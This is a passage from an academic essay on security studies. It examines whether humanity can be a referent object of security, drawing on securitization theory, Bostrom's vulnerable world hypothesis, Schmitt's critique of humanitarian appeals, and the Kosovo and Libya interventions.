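Wæver held that security is "articulated only from a specific place, in an institutional voice, by elites". Hansen criticised this view in a 2000 article, using the example of honour killings in Pakistan. A woman who fears that her relatives will kill her may put herself in greater danger by asking publicly for help. If she stays silent for that reason, scholars using securitization theory will not detect a security problem. McDonald adds that scholars who concentrate on leaders' speeches can end up reinforcing the silence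 of people with less power.

A defender of the theory can fairly reply that it describes who has the power to raise an alarm without approving of the result. But Wæver also recommended working with the concept of security as states use it, and someone who follows this advice will mostly study dangers that worry governments. The objection is just as serious for humanity, because future generations cannot speak and someone living now has to raise the alarm for them.

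Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, which sets conditions for starting and fighting a war, to judge when securitization is justified. The threat must be real and existential, and the thing under threat must be worth protecting, which for Floyd means that it meets basic human needs. Those who act must sincerely intend to protect it. They must also expect to do more good than harm, and to have a better chance of success than less harmful measures.

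On this account a state has no automatic claim to emergency measures, and a government that starves or tortures its people may have none. A real threat is also not enough to make the measures acceptable. In August 2014 Liberia's government sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in the capital, to stop Ebola. Food prices rose, residents tried to break out, and a fifteen-year-old boy died after soldiers opened fire. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days, and residents later did much of the work of finding cases. The threat was real and the people of West Point were worth protecting, but the quarantine probably fails Floyd's last condition.

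Floyd's conditions require someone to judge whether a threat really exists. Wæver had avoided making that judgement, and Wolfers thought nobody could make it with full objectivity. The requirement makes the conditions harder to apply, but without it a theory gives no way to distinguish a real threat, such as Ebola, from a nonexistent one, such as Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction.

### Neocleous against security as such

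For Wæver, emergency politics does harm when it spreads beyond the cases that need it. Mark Neocleous, in *Against security* (2000), thinks it does harm even in those cases. The Latin *securitas* meant freedom from care, and English writers in the sixteenth century could use "security" to mean a sinful carelessness. By the late eighteenth century, liberals had come to treat security as a good and closely associated it with liberty and private property.

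Neocleous then discusses Hegel and Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who wrote on policing. Both thought that a system of private property always produces a class of poor people, some of whom might threaten it. They gave the task of preventing that threat to the police, a word that then also covered street lighting, food prices and poor relief. Neocleous concludes that security seems to protect everyone but in practice preserves an unequal social order. Calling poverty a security problem therefore depoliticizes it, because officials manage the poor without anyone having to discuss who owns what. He wants critical thinkers to drop the concept of security.

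West Point partly supports Neocleous's argument that security protects property owners. Crowding and a lack of toilets and clean water made the slum vulnerable to disease, and the government's first response was to send soldiers to keep the residents in. But the Ghanaian schoolgirl's wish to walk safely at night has little to do with guarding property, and poor people often suffer most where there are no police. Neocleous gives good reason to ask whom a security measure protects, but he does not show that it always protects property owners.

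### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Much of what governments do in the name of security involves no dramatic announcement. In August 2001 Australia's government used its navy to turn away the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum seekers, and presented the asylum seekers as an immediate threat. The episode looks like a textbook securitization, although McDonald points out that Australia had been locking up asylum seekers in detention centres for years, so part of the emergency response was already routine. Andrew Neal, who interviewed British politicians and studied parliamentary records from the 1980s onwards, argues that security has become a normal part of professional politics. If he is right, security and politics are now less distinct in practice than in Wæver's theory.

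In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Olaf Corry proposed that governments have a second way of treating a danger as serious, "riskification", which turns an issue into a risk rather than a threat. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as a virus. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a shortage of hospital beds or a crowded market where animal viruses can infect people. Governments try to defeat a threat and can then stop, but they respond to a risk by making lasting changes to their own society, so the work never ends.

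*Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares both approaches with ordinary policymaking. The table adapts this comparison and adds the examples from the epidemic and the danger listed for ordinary politics.

| | Threat-based politics | Risk-based politics | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the problem appears | An existential threat that demands action now | A serious danger that is always present | One problem among many |
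| Who leads | Political leaders and security agencies | Experts and technical officials | The usual ministries, parties and interest groups |
| Typical means | Special powers, force, diverted resources | Monitoring, modelling, precaution | Laws, budgets, negotiation |
| In the epidemic | Soldiers close the border | Laboratories test sewage for new viruses | Parliament debates sick pay |
| Main danger | Leaders escape democratic control | Political choices pass as technical ones, and monitoring spreads | Help comes too late |

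Barquet and colleagues used the comparison to study how four cities were adapting to climate change: Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. They read plans, interviewed local officials and experts, and found that risk-based politics dominated in all four cities, though its form varied. It depoliticized the problem and lacked urgency, which they think may prevent more ambitious changes. Officials can use a model to estimate which streets will flood, for example, but whether to protect the harbour or the housing estate first is a political choice.

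These are wealthy cities in well-run democracies, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how much harm the lack of drama does. Dordrecht lies on an island among rivers, and its residents may be content for engineers to protect them from flooding without much debate.

Earlier work from the same project helps explain why calling a problem a security issue may change so little. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) argued that three existing features of a policy field can weaken or block securitization: how government is organised, how people already think about danger, and which interests are established there. For example, a ministry that has managed floods for a century will probably keep managing them in much the same way after a speech calling them a threat to survival.

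The choice between threat and risk is also separate from the choice of referent object. *The securitisation of climate change* (2016), by Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann, compares Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States. It distinguishes territorial, individual and planetary referent objects and combines each with either a security or a risk approach. Governments don't treat everything they call a security issue alike. *Emergency measures* describes how leading participants in the "war on terror" responded in radically different ways to the security implications of terrorism and of climate change. Naming humanity as the thing in danger therefore doesn't commit anyone to emergency politics, contrary to what Wæver feared.

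### Can humanity have emergencies?

Sears asserted that the logic of national security, which puts survival first, also applies to humankind. Part of that logic does apply, since survival is a clearer idea for humanity than for a state. A state can disappear without anyone dying, as Czechoslovakia did.

Other parts of the theory are hard to apply to the security of individuals and humanity. Wæver described security as a contest of wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another, but a mutating virus has no will. National emergencies also need someone with the authority to declare them. Hobbes gave the sovereign the right to judge both the dangers and how to meet them, but humanity has no sovereign. Buzan and Wæver, who later extended their theory to larger referent objects in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), accepted that audiences are hard to find for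 claims about the security of individuals or the whole world.

The most serious difference is that emergency powers against a threat to humanity might have no natural end. The minister in the epidemic asks for special powers for eighteen months and can promise to give them up afterward. But humanity survives in the long run only if the yearly risk of extinction falls and stays low, so a danger to the species might never be over.

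Wæver ended his essay by accepting that securitization may sometimes seem necessary, for example to prevent a return to power rivalry and war in Europe. If preventing a war is a good enough reason, preventing extinction surely could be too. That leaves open what measures the danger would justify, and for how long.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. When the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to require uranium or plutonium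 that only large organisations can produce. If it had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, anyone could have destroyed a city.

The argument starts from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- states have a limited ability to stop people before they act;
- the world has a limited ability to solve problems that require all states to cooperate;
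- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Easy bombs are one way this could happen. States might also gain an overwhelming advantage from striking first, or millions of people might each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, with catastrophic combined effects.

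Bostrom considers four kinds of remedy. He thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and very costly, though he favours delaying especially dangerous inventions. Changing people's motives would not be enough against bombs that were easy to make unless it reached almost everybody. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones monitored constantly by software. If the software detects suspicious activity, an official looks at the recording and may send help or the police. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

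Nick Bostrom did not recommend building the surveillance system he described in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He gave its "freedom tag" an Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system could be used. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but argued that nobody should be confident it is false. He thought surveillance and world governance would protect against many dangers, but that other reasons could outweigh this benefit. He warned that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone's life, and that a single world order could fail everywhere at once.

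Critics of strong world government think the last of these dangers deserves more weight. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2018, when a draft of Bostrom's paper was already circulating, that a world government could commit "collective suicide", because one bad decision would apply to everyone. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had warned in 2008 that a totalitarian world state could last far longer than past dictatorships, because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with or escape to.

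Bostrom's own definitions strengthen this objection. A permanent world tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, whereas humanity might recover from the deaths of 15 per cent of its members. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but had a 10 per cent chance of producing a permanent dictatorship. The chance of either disaster would rise to about 12 per cent, and most of that would be the chance of permanent dictatorship.

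The system would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, tried each year to use a weapon that could destroy civilization. If the tags had a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each of them, the chance of catching all 800 would be only about 45 per cent. And if the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, officials would have to investigate 800,000 innocent people, a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom can answer that some protection is better than none, and that people might stop trying if they expected to be caught. But if a single user could destroy civilization, even very good surveillance might delay its destruction by only a few years.

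In Corry's terms, Bostrom describes a risk, because he points to conditions that would make a catastrophe possible and names no enemy or existing weapon. Yet the remedy, the freedom tag, would be permanent and would intrude on people's lives more than almost any wartime emergency has. It would combine the powers that governments claim against a threat, which worried Wæver, with monitoring that spreads with little public debate, which worried Barquet and colleagues.

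It also fails Floyd's first condition, because no existential threat of this kind yet exists. Bostrom's best reply is that by the time someone draws a black ball, it may be too late to start building the means to contain it. That is a good reason to prepare, but preparation can be much narrower than watching everyone. Bostrom has suggested that a few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Parliaments could require this through ordinary legislation, which they could later amend or repeal. However, lawmakers can write such rules only for dangers that someone has already thought of, and Bostrom most fears an invention whose danger nobody recognises until it exists.

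## Who is counted in humanity, and who acts in its name

Officials would have to monitor Bostrom's freedom tags, and they would act for humanity without having been chosen by it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt raised this problem in *The Concept of the Political* (1927). He asked who would hold the "frightening power" that would come with a single organisation running the whole world's economy and technology, and he did not believe that such an organisation would run itself.

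Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before Hitler came to power, but he joined them in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Carl Schmitt*, he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German law of Jewish influence. Rivals pushed him out of his leading positions in 1936, and he never repented. Scholars still disagree about how much he acted from ambition and how much from conviction. His argument about humanity predates the dictatorship and may still be sound, but it was not impartial, since its targets included the League of Nations, which he saw as a possible tool of the powers that had defeated Germany.

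### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt's argument has five steps:

1. A group is political if it distinguishes friends from enemies and its members might have to kill or die because of that distinction.
2. An enemy is still a human being, so humanity includes every possible human enemy and has none of its own.
3. Humanity therefore cannot fight a war, and any war in its name is really the war of a particular state or alliance.
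4. That state claims the word "humanity" for its own side and denies it to its opponent.
5. An opponent outside humanity has no claim to restraint, so the war can become extremely inhuman.

Schmitt summed this up with the line "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", adapted from the French anarchist Proudhon. His historical example was the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who approved of Francis Bacon's claim that nature itself had outlawed certain peoples, such as American Indians who ate human flesh. Schmitt observed that settlers then exterminated the Indians of North America. He added that one day a people might be outlawed just for being unable to pay its debts. German readers, whose country owed heavy reparations, would have understood that he meant Germany.

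Schmitt's argument starts from a narrow definition of the political, under which a dispute over taxes or vaccines is not political unless people might kill each other over it. Without that definition, the rest of the argument still applies to wars but hardly to a treaty or a vaccination campaign in humanity's name, because a virus is not a human enemy. Schmitt said that humanity has no enemy "at least not on this planet", which allows for alien enemies and, according to some recent warnings, AI.

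The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. A state that fights "in the name of humanity" may be claiming to act as humanity's agent, or only to be helping the victims because they are human beings. A lifeguard who rescues a stranger because the stranger is a human being does not claim to represent the public. The second claim also does not put the opponent outside humanity, because if being human is reason enough to help the victims, it is also a reason to treat captured enemy soldiers decently.

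Schmitt's fifth step is a prediction that has sometimes come true, but governments have not needed the idea of a common humanity to treat people as outside it. The regime Schmitt served murdered millions in the name of race. His argument therefore shows that the appeal to humanity can be abused, and why the abuse is dangerous, but not that every such appeal is false. To judge a particular case, one has to ask whether the victims were really in danger and who decided how to respond.

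### Kosovo, 1999

In Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, government forces were fighting an Albanian insurgency and driving civilians from their homes. When talks failed in March 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which included Serbia. NATO had no mandate from the UN Security Council, where Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed one.

Five weeks into the war, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended it, with obvious unease, against Schmitt's argument. In *Bestiality and humanity* (Habermas, 1999), he wrote that 300,000 people had suffered murder, terror or expulsion before the bombing began. He thought the selfish motives that critics attributed to NATO, such as keeping out refugees or extending American influence, were too weak to explain such a costly and risky operation.

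Habermas's more general answer to Schmitt was that law can prevent what Schmitt feared. If courts try crimes against humanity as they try other crimes, the accused is a defendant with rights rather than a monster to destroy. Habermas admitted that this law was largely missing in Kosovo, where NATO was relying on moral norms that no recognised body could enforce. He asked what Europeans would say if an alliance in Asia did the same with its own reading of human rights.

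NATO's bombing lasted 78 days. Serbian forces then withdrew, and most of the roughly 850,000 people who had fled or been driven abroad soon returned. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombs. These deaths illustrate what Zehfuss (2012), in *Contemporary Western War and the Idea of Humanity*, calls the paradox of protecting humanity by means that undermine this aim. An independent commission estimated that about 10,000 people died in Kosovo during the campaign, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. The commission judged the intervention illegal but legitimate. Critics reply that most of the killing and expulsion came after the bombing started. Habermas thought Belgrade had planned the expulsions beforehand, and he may well be right, but the bombing took eleven weeks to stop them. Afterwards perhaps 200,000 Serbs, Roma and others left the province, many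 under attack from Albanians.

The trial of Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, counts against Schmitt's prediction. A UN tribunal indicted him, and he defended himself in court at The Hague for four years until he died in 2006, which is hardly how states treat an outlaw of humanity. But the tribunal's prosecutor decided not to open an investigation into NATO's bombing, and Schmitt would have expected the winners to escape trial.

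As Habermas had worried, Russia later imitated the argument for intervening in Kosovo. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in 2022 he said that he was invading Ukraine to protect people from genocide. The International Court of Justice said that it had seen no evidence of genocide and ordered Russia to stop. Russia kept fighting, which shows that an independent court can expose a false appeal to humanity but cannot stop a war unless its orders are backed by force.

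Habermas (2006), in *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law still have a chance*, identified a newer rival to international law, the idea that a superpower's liberal values could replace it. Schmitt's argument is most effective against this idea, because that idea would let one state decide what humanity requires. Although on the left, Mouffe (1999), in *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt*, also read Schmitt as a warning to complacent liberals that humanitarian language was displacing real political choices.

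### What governments accepted in 2005

After the Kosovo war, the Canadian government set up an independent commission on intervention, chaired by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat. Its December 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, focused on what people in danger were owed rather than on whether outsiders had a right to intervene. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, the commission replaced "sovereignty as control" with "sovereignty as responsibility". A state has a duty to protect its people, and if it cannot or will not, the duty passes to other states.

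The UN's members took up the idea at their 2005 summit, in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the final document, but removed much of what had made it bold:

| | Commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for action | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or feared | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When outsiders may use force | The state is unable or unwilling to act, or is itself responsible | Peaceful means are inadequate and the state is "manifestly failing" |
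| Tests for using force | Right intention, last resort, proportionate means, reasonable prospects | None |
| Who decides | The Security Council first, with the General Assembly or regional bodies as fallbacks | The Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis" |
| The veto | Permanent members should not use it unless their vital interests are at stake | No mention |

Paragraph 138 gives each state responsibility for its own population. Paragraph 139 covers outside help and, if that fails, force. Neither would have made the Kosovo war legal. The two paragraphs partly answer Schmitt, because under them no state or alliance may decide for itself that it speaks for humanity. But he had already objected that the League of Nations did not abolish war and only approved the wars of certain coalitions. He could say the same of the Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto action against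 themselves or their friends. They often disagree, however, so none can easily get the Council to approve its own wars.

### Libya, 2011

The principle had its most important test in Libya. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and the protests became an armed revolt. Gaddafi promised to hunt down his opponents "house by house". By mid-March his army was close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone.

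On 17 March the Security Council passed resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and the areas where they lived, but excluded a foreign occupation force. It also demanded a ceasefire, but did not mention removing Gaddafi.

Western aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the bombing went on for seven months and increasingly helped the rebels win. France dropped weapons to them, and Qatar later admitted sending hundreds of soldiers. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. In October NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him.

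NATO could plausibly argue that civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi ruled. But by that reasoning, permission to protect people from any dangerous government is also permission to overthrow it, and several Security Council members would have refused to give permission for that.

The number of people the war killed is uncertain. A minister in the new government said in September 2011 that at least 30,000 had died. Sixteen months later the government had confirmed only 4,700 dead and 2,100 missing on the rebel side, and it thought the other side's losses were similar. NATO's bombs caused few of the civilian deaths that investigators could document. Human Rights Watch found 72 civilian deaths in the strikes it examined.

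Whether the intervention saved lives depends on what would have happened in Benghazi without it. Two senior figures in the campaign, Ivo Daalder and James Stavridis, claimed it saved tens of thousands. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2013 that Gaddafi had not massacred civilians in the towns he had already retaken. In his view, the war would soon have ended with about 1,100 dead if NATO had not intervened, and the intervention multiplied the toll at least sevenfold. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi.

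Suppose Kuperman is right that the intervention most likely led to about 7,000 extra deaths, but there was also some chance of a massacre that would have killed 30,000 people without it. The intervention would then save lives on average only if that chance was above 23 per cent. Nobody could have calculated that chance in the few days available, but Gaddafi's guards had killed about 1,200 inmates at a single prison in 1996. The decision to stop his army at Benghazi therefore seems easier to defend than the seven months of intervention that followed. This calculation leaves out the later civil wars, which some people blame on the intervention and others on the failure to help Libya afterwards.

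In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Syria's violence against protesters. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. This may have been an excuse, because Syria was Russia's ally and hosted a Russian naval base. South Africa's abstention is better evidence that Libya influenced the vote, because South Africa had supported the Libyan resolution and had no such stake in Syria. It abstained because it feared another regime change. Yet four months later it voted for a second resolution on Syria, which Russia and China also vetoed. Libya probably made some governments more suspicious for a time, but Russia might well have protected Syria anyway. The UN later estimated that more than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the Syrian war.

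### Chandler, Duffield and their critics

David Chandler, a British scholar of international relations, saw a more basic problem than a stretched mandate. In *From Kosovo to Kabul* (2002), he argued that a foreign policy based on human rights gives Western governments power over people who cannot hold them to account. A Libyan whose house NATO bombed could not vote against the leaders who ordered the campaign. Those leaders gained a sense of moral purpose and could leave when they lost interest. The essay on E-International Relations reports a similar objection, that "sovereignty as responsibility" creates a hierarchy in which strong states judge weak ones.

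Mark Duffield's *Development, Security and Unending War* (2007) focuses on aid. It distinguishes "insured" people, who have pensions, health services and welfare, from "non-insured" people, whom aid programmes expect to get by largely on their own. Human security programmes may help a Sudanese farmer dig a well, but they seldom offer him anything like a European pension. In Duffield's account, policy applies different standards to the two groups even though the word "human" suggests one standard for everyone. Duffield thought the wider purpose of these programmes was to keep poverty and disorder from spreading to rich countries.

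Defenders of the responsibility to protect, such as Evans and the Australian scholar Alex Bellamy, answer that it consists mostly of prevention and help. Their favourite example is Kenya, where more than 1,000 people died after a disputed election at the end of 2007. Kofi Annan, a former UN secretary-general, persuaded the rivals to share power, and no foreign army was involved. The principle is also not simply a Western one. The African Union's founding treaty, which African governments adopted in 2000, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

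These replies weaken the charge of hierarchy but do not give the Libyan any way to complain. In November 2011, Brazil proposed "responsibility while protecting", under which the Security Council would monitor how states used a mandate and make them report back. The Western powers showed little enthusiasm for the proposal, and Brazil soon stopped pressing it.

Duffield is right about the double standard, but basic aid, such as a well, is still better than none. His argument supports more generous programmes at least as well as it supports abandoning the idea of human security. The essay on E-International Relations argues for spending more on building capable states, citing a study of over 140 countries in which stronger institutions were associated with better respect for human rights. That spending would narrow Duffield's gap between the insured and the non-insured, although a stronger state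 may also have a more powerful secret police.

Chandler's objection leaves out the people nobody helps. In November 2024, eleven months before the massacre at El Fasher, Russia alone vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire and the protection of civilians in Sudan. The resolution authorised no troops and might have changed nothing, but the victims did not suffer because powerful states cared too much about humanity.

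### People left out of "humanity"

In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave their atoll so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them it was "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They agreed to go, expecting to return. The United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini, and the atoll is still too contaminated for its people to resettle.

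Hobson and Corry have such dangers in mind when they criticise Sears's framework. They question its choice of humanity as the referent object, and they also worry about extending security from threats to risks and from the state to the planet.

In their view, "humanity" has never been a neutral label. Colonisers classed some peoples as savages and grouped them with nature. Australia's 1901 constitution said that "aboriginal natives shall not be counted" in reckoning the population, a provision that remained in force until a referendum in 1967. Speaking of a single humanity also hides how unequally people cause and suffer from the dangers it faces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Oxfam estimates that in 2019 the richest tenth of the world's people produced half of global carbon emissions and the poorest half about 8 per cent.

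Somebody also has to decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it. Hobson and Corry see a danger that "a global security elite", working within the existing hierarchy of nations, will make these decisions. Drawing on Schmitt, they fear that a dominant power's interests could be taken for everyone's. They still credit Sears with stating assumptions that others had left implicit, but doubt that national security is as obsolete as he hoped.

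The history is damning, but it does not show that the idea of humanity was at fault. The Indians Pufendorf wrote about suffered because Europeans put them outside humanity, and the remedy was to include them. Opponents of slavery understood this when they put the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" on their medallions. Without some idea of common humanity, it is hard to explain why it was wrong to leave Aboriginal people out of the count.

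Humanity can also be a common referent object when some people are more exposed to a threat than others. The 1992 UN climate convention calls climate change a "common concern of humankind" and gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", with more expected of rich countries. It does not settle who gets to speak for humankind.

### Small groups of experts

In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One team calculated that the chance was below one in 50 million and found this reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance was equivalent to an expected 120 deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he objected to letting a few scientists, whom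 the laboratories had chosen to consult, decide what risk was acceptable by their own criteria. There were good theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower, and the collider did no harm, but physicists have no special authority to decide how large a risk everyone else should bear.

Cremer and Kemp make the same complaint about the whole study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, which first appeared in 2021, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines three beliefs:

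- transhumanism, the view that it would be good for people to become, or give way to, beings with much greater abilities;
- total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of well-being;
- strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men. The researchers cluster at a few universities, and much of their funding comes from technology billionaires.

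These values affect which futures count as disasters. For instance, Bostrom's "permanent stagnation" is a disaster only to people who value advanced technology very highly. Ord's definition looks more neutral because it leaves "potential" open. He hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without already having some idea of what that potential is.

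They also fear what governments might do with the idea. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its broad surveillance powers long outlasted the emergency. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. In their view, governments could use a threat of extinction to justify even more extreme measures, including the surveillance described in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

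Cremer and Kemp propose two main remedies. The first is for researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from what would be good or bad about it, because people with very different values can agree on the likelihood. The second is for citizens' assemblies to examine policies before governments adopt them. Cremer and Kemp expect varied groups to make fewer mistakes than uniform ones, and citizens to be more careful than their leaders because citizens would be among those killed.

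Separating the two subjects is sensible and would take little effort. The case for assemblies is less certain. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. Ordinary people are also not always cautious with other people's lives. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike to save 20,000 American soldiers, whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million. Those were quick survey answers, and people might think differently after a week of discussion, but the result suggests that an assembly drawn from one country should not decide for the world.

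Organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change tried a wider version in 2021, choosing 100 people by lottery from around the world, or about one member for every 80 million people. Governments were free to ignore what the members said, and future generations had no seats. If Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is roughly right, everyone now alive makes up less than a millionth of the people whose existence is at stake, and a longtermist could call the living an elite. It is still much fairer to let everyone alive decide than to leave the decision to a few dozen people.

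### Chakrabarty's case for thinking as a species

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty had spent much of his career criticising European ideas presented as universal, but climate change persuaded him that historians needed the idea of "humanity". In *The climate of history* (2009) he accepted that industrial capitalism, mostly in the West, had caused the crisis. But farming, and so every later society, depended on a stable climate that came about by luck after the last ice age, a condition he described as independent of capitalism or socialism. A history of capitalism can explain who burned the coal, but not why a few degrees of warming endanger human life. Explaining that requires seeing people as a species that depends on other species.

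Chakrabarty himself raised the objection that talk of the species may let the rich share the blame with poor people who have emitted almost nothing. He saw no conflict between thinking of humans as a species and asking more of rich countries. He also denied that people can experience themselves as a species, since each person experiences only a particular life. In his view, people are united by a shared catastrophe rather than a shared identity, and he called the resulting story a "negative universal history". In *Climate and Capital* (2014), he wrote that the story of divided human lives needs the story of the species as a supplement.

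In the 2009 essay, Chakrabarty wrote that climate change, unlike capitalism's other crises, leaves "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged", and gave the example of fires in wealthy parts of California. Critics objected to this claim in particular, replying that the rich have insurance and cars to escape in. *Beyond the Intimations of Mortality* argues that his whole approach is apolitical.

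In *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016), Chakrabarty agreed that the poor would suffer more, at least for now. But he argued that extreme warming would also harm the descendants of the rich, and that if the rich could use their money to escape it, they would have little reason to act, since "rich nations were never known for their altruism". Both sides are probably right, but at different levels of warming. The 2022 floods affected 33 million people in Pakistan, which produces under 1 per cent of the world's emissions. Several more degrees of warming might leave few places unharmed.

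Chakrabarty then imagined a mass extinction that only the rich survived, and asked whether the human species would still have survived. It would have, but the example supports his critics more than it supports him, because a policy aimed only at the survival of the species could count that outcome as a success. His own advice was to "zoom in" on injustice between people as well as "zoom out" to the species, and a policy that did both would have to protect individuals too.

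Hobson and Corry say the shared outlook Chakrabarty hopes for is perhaps desirable, but they doubt that any global interest can be free of particular ones. They are right, and Chakrabarty had already said much the same when he rejected "the myth of a global identity". He gives a good reason to keep humanity as a referent object, but does not say who should act for it.

### Other animals and ecosystems

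In November 2020 Denmark's government ordered farmers to kill all their mink, some 15 to 17 million animals, because a mutated coronavirus had spread from mink to people. The government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds, and the agriculture minister resigned. Most of the public argument was about the law and the farmers' livelihoods. Because human beings were the referent object, the mink counted only as a source of infection.

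Chakrabarty suspects that climate change has exposed a limit in political thought, which has no settled idea of justice towards other forms of life. Philosophers have extended rights to some animals, usually those that can feel, but this leaves out most of the living things that an extinction would destroy. Including all living things is no easier, because life on Earth depends on bacteria and viruses, some of which kill people.

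In *Ecological Security* (2021), Matt McDonald, the critic of the Copenhagen School, proposed that the referent object of security should be the resilience of ecosystems, meaning their ability to keep functioning as conditions change. He argues that protecting it also protects poor people, future generations and other species, whom other approaches to climate security neglect. A defence ministry worried about climate change may build sea walls around its naval bases. Sea walls don't protect ecosystems such as coral reefs, so ecological security would put cutting emissions first.

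Audra Mitchell went further in "Only Human?" (2014), arguing that people do not live apart from other beings and so cannot be secure apart from them. She treats a "world" as the thing that can be harmed, meaning a community of people, animals, plants, places and objects that make one another's lives possible. If the sea submerges an island, the islanders may all reach safety and still have lost their world. The concept describes what happened to the people of Bikini better than a death count would. But it would be hard to use in a budget, because worlds overlap and it is hard to say where one ends.

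Under McDonald's proposal, protecting the whole may mean sacrificing individuals, a difficulty that also arises with humanity. Between 2011 and 2015 conservationists dropped poison across the island of South Georgia to kill the rats that were eating its seabirds' eggs and chicks. The birds recovered, and for the ecosystem this was a great success, but someone who cared about each animal would have to weigh the birds against the rats. Ecosystems also change on their own, so people still have to choose which state to protect.

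Humanity has no office comparable to the one that represents New Zealand's Whanganui River. A legislature can appoint someone to act for an ecosystem, which cannot choose a representative itself. In 2017 the country's parliament made the river a legal person and created an office for two people to speak on its behalf. The river's Māori tribes nominate one and the government nominates the other.

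## When states have treated a danger as a threat to all humanity

The Whanganui has two guardians because New Zealand's parliament had the authority to create them. No parliament has that kind of authority over states, so anyone who wants humanity protected has to persuade governments to do it, especially those with the most dangerous weapons and the largest economies. Since 1945, scientists, diplomats and campaigners have tried to do this for nuclear weapons, germ warfare, ozone depletion, climate change and several other dangers. They succeeded almost completely with ozone depletion, but in most other cases they failed or got only part of what they wanted.

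### Buzan and Wæver on claims larger than the state

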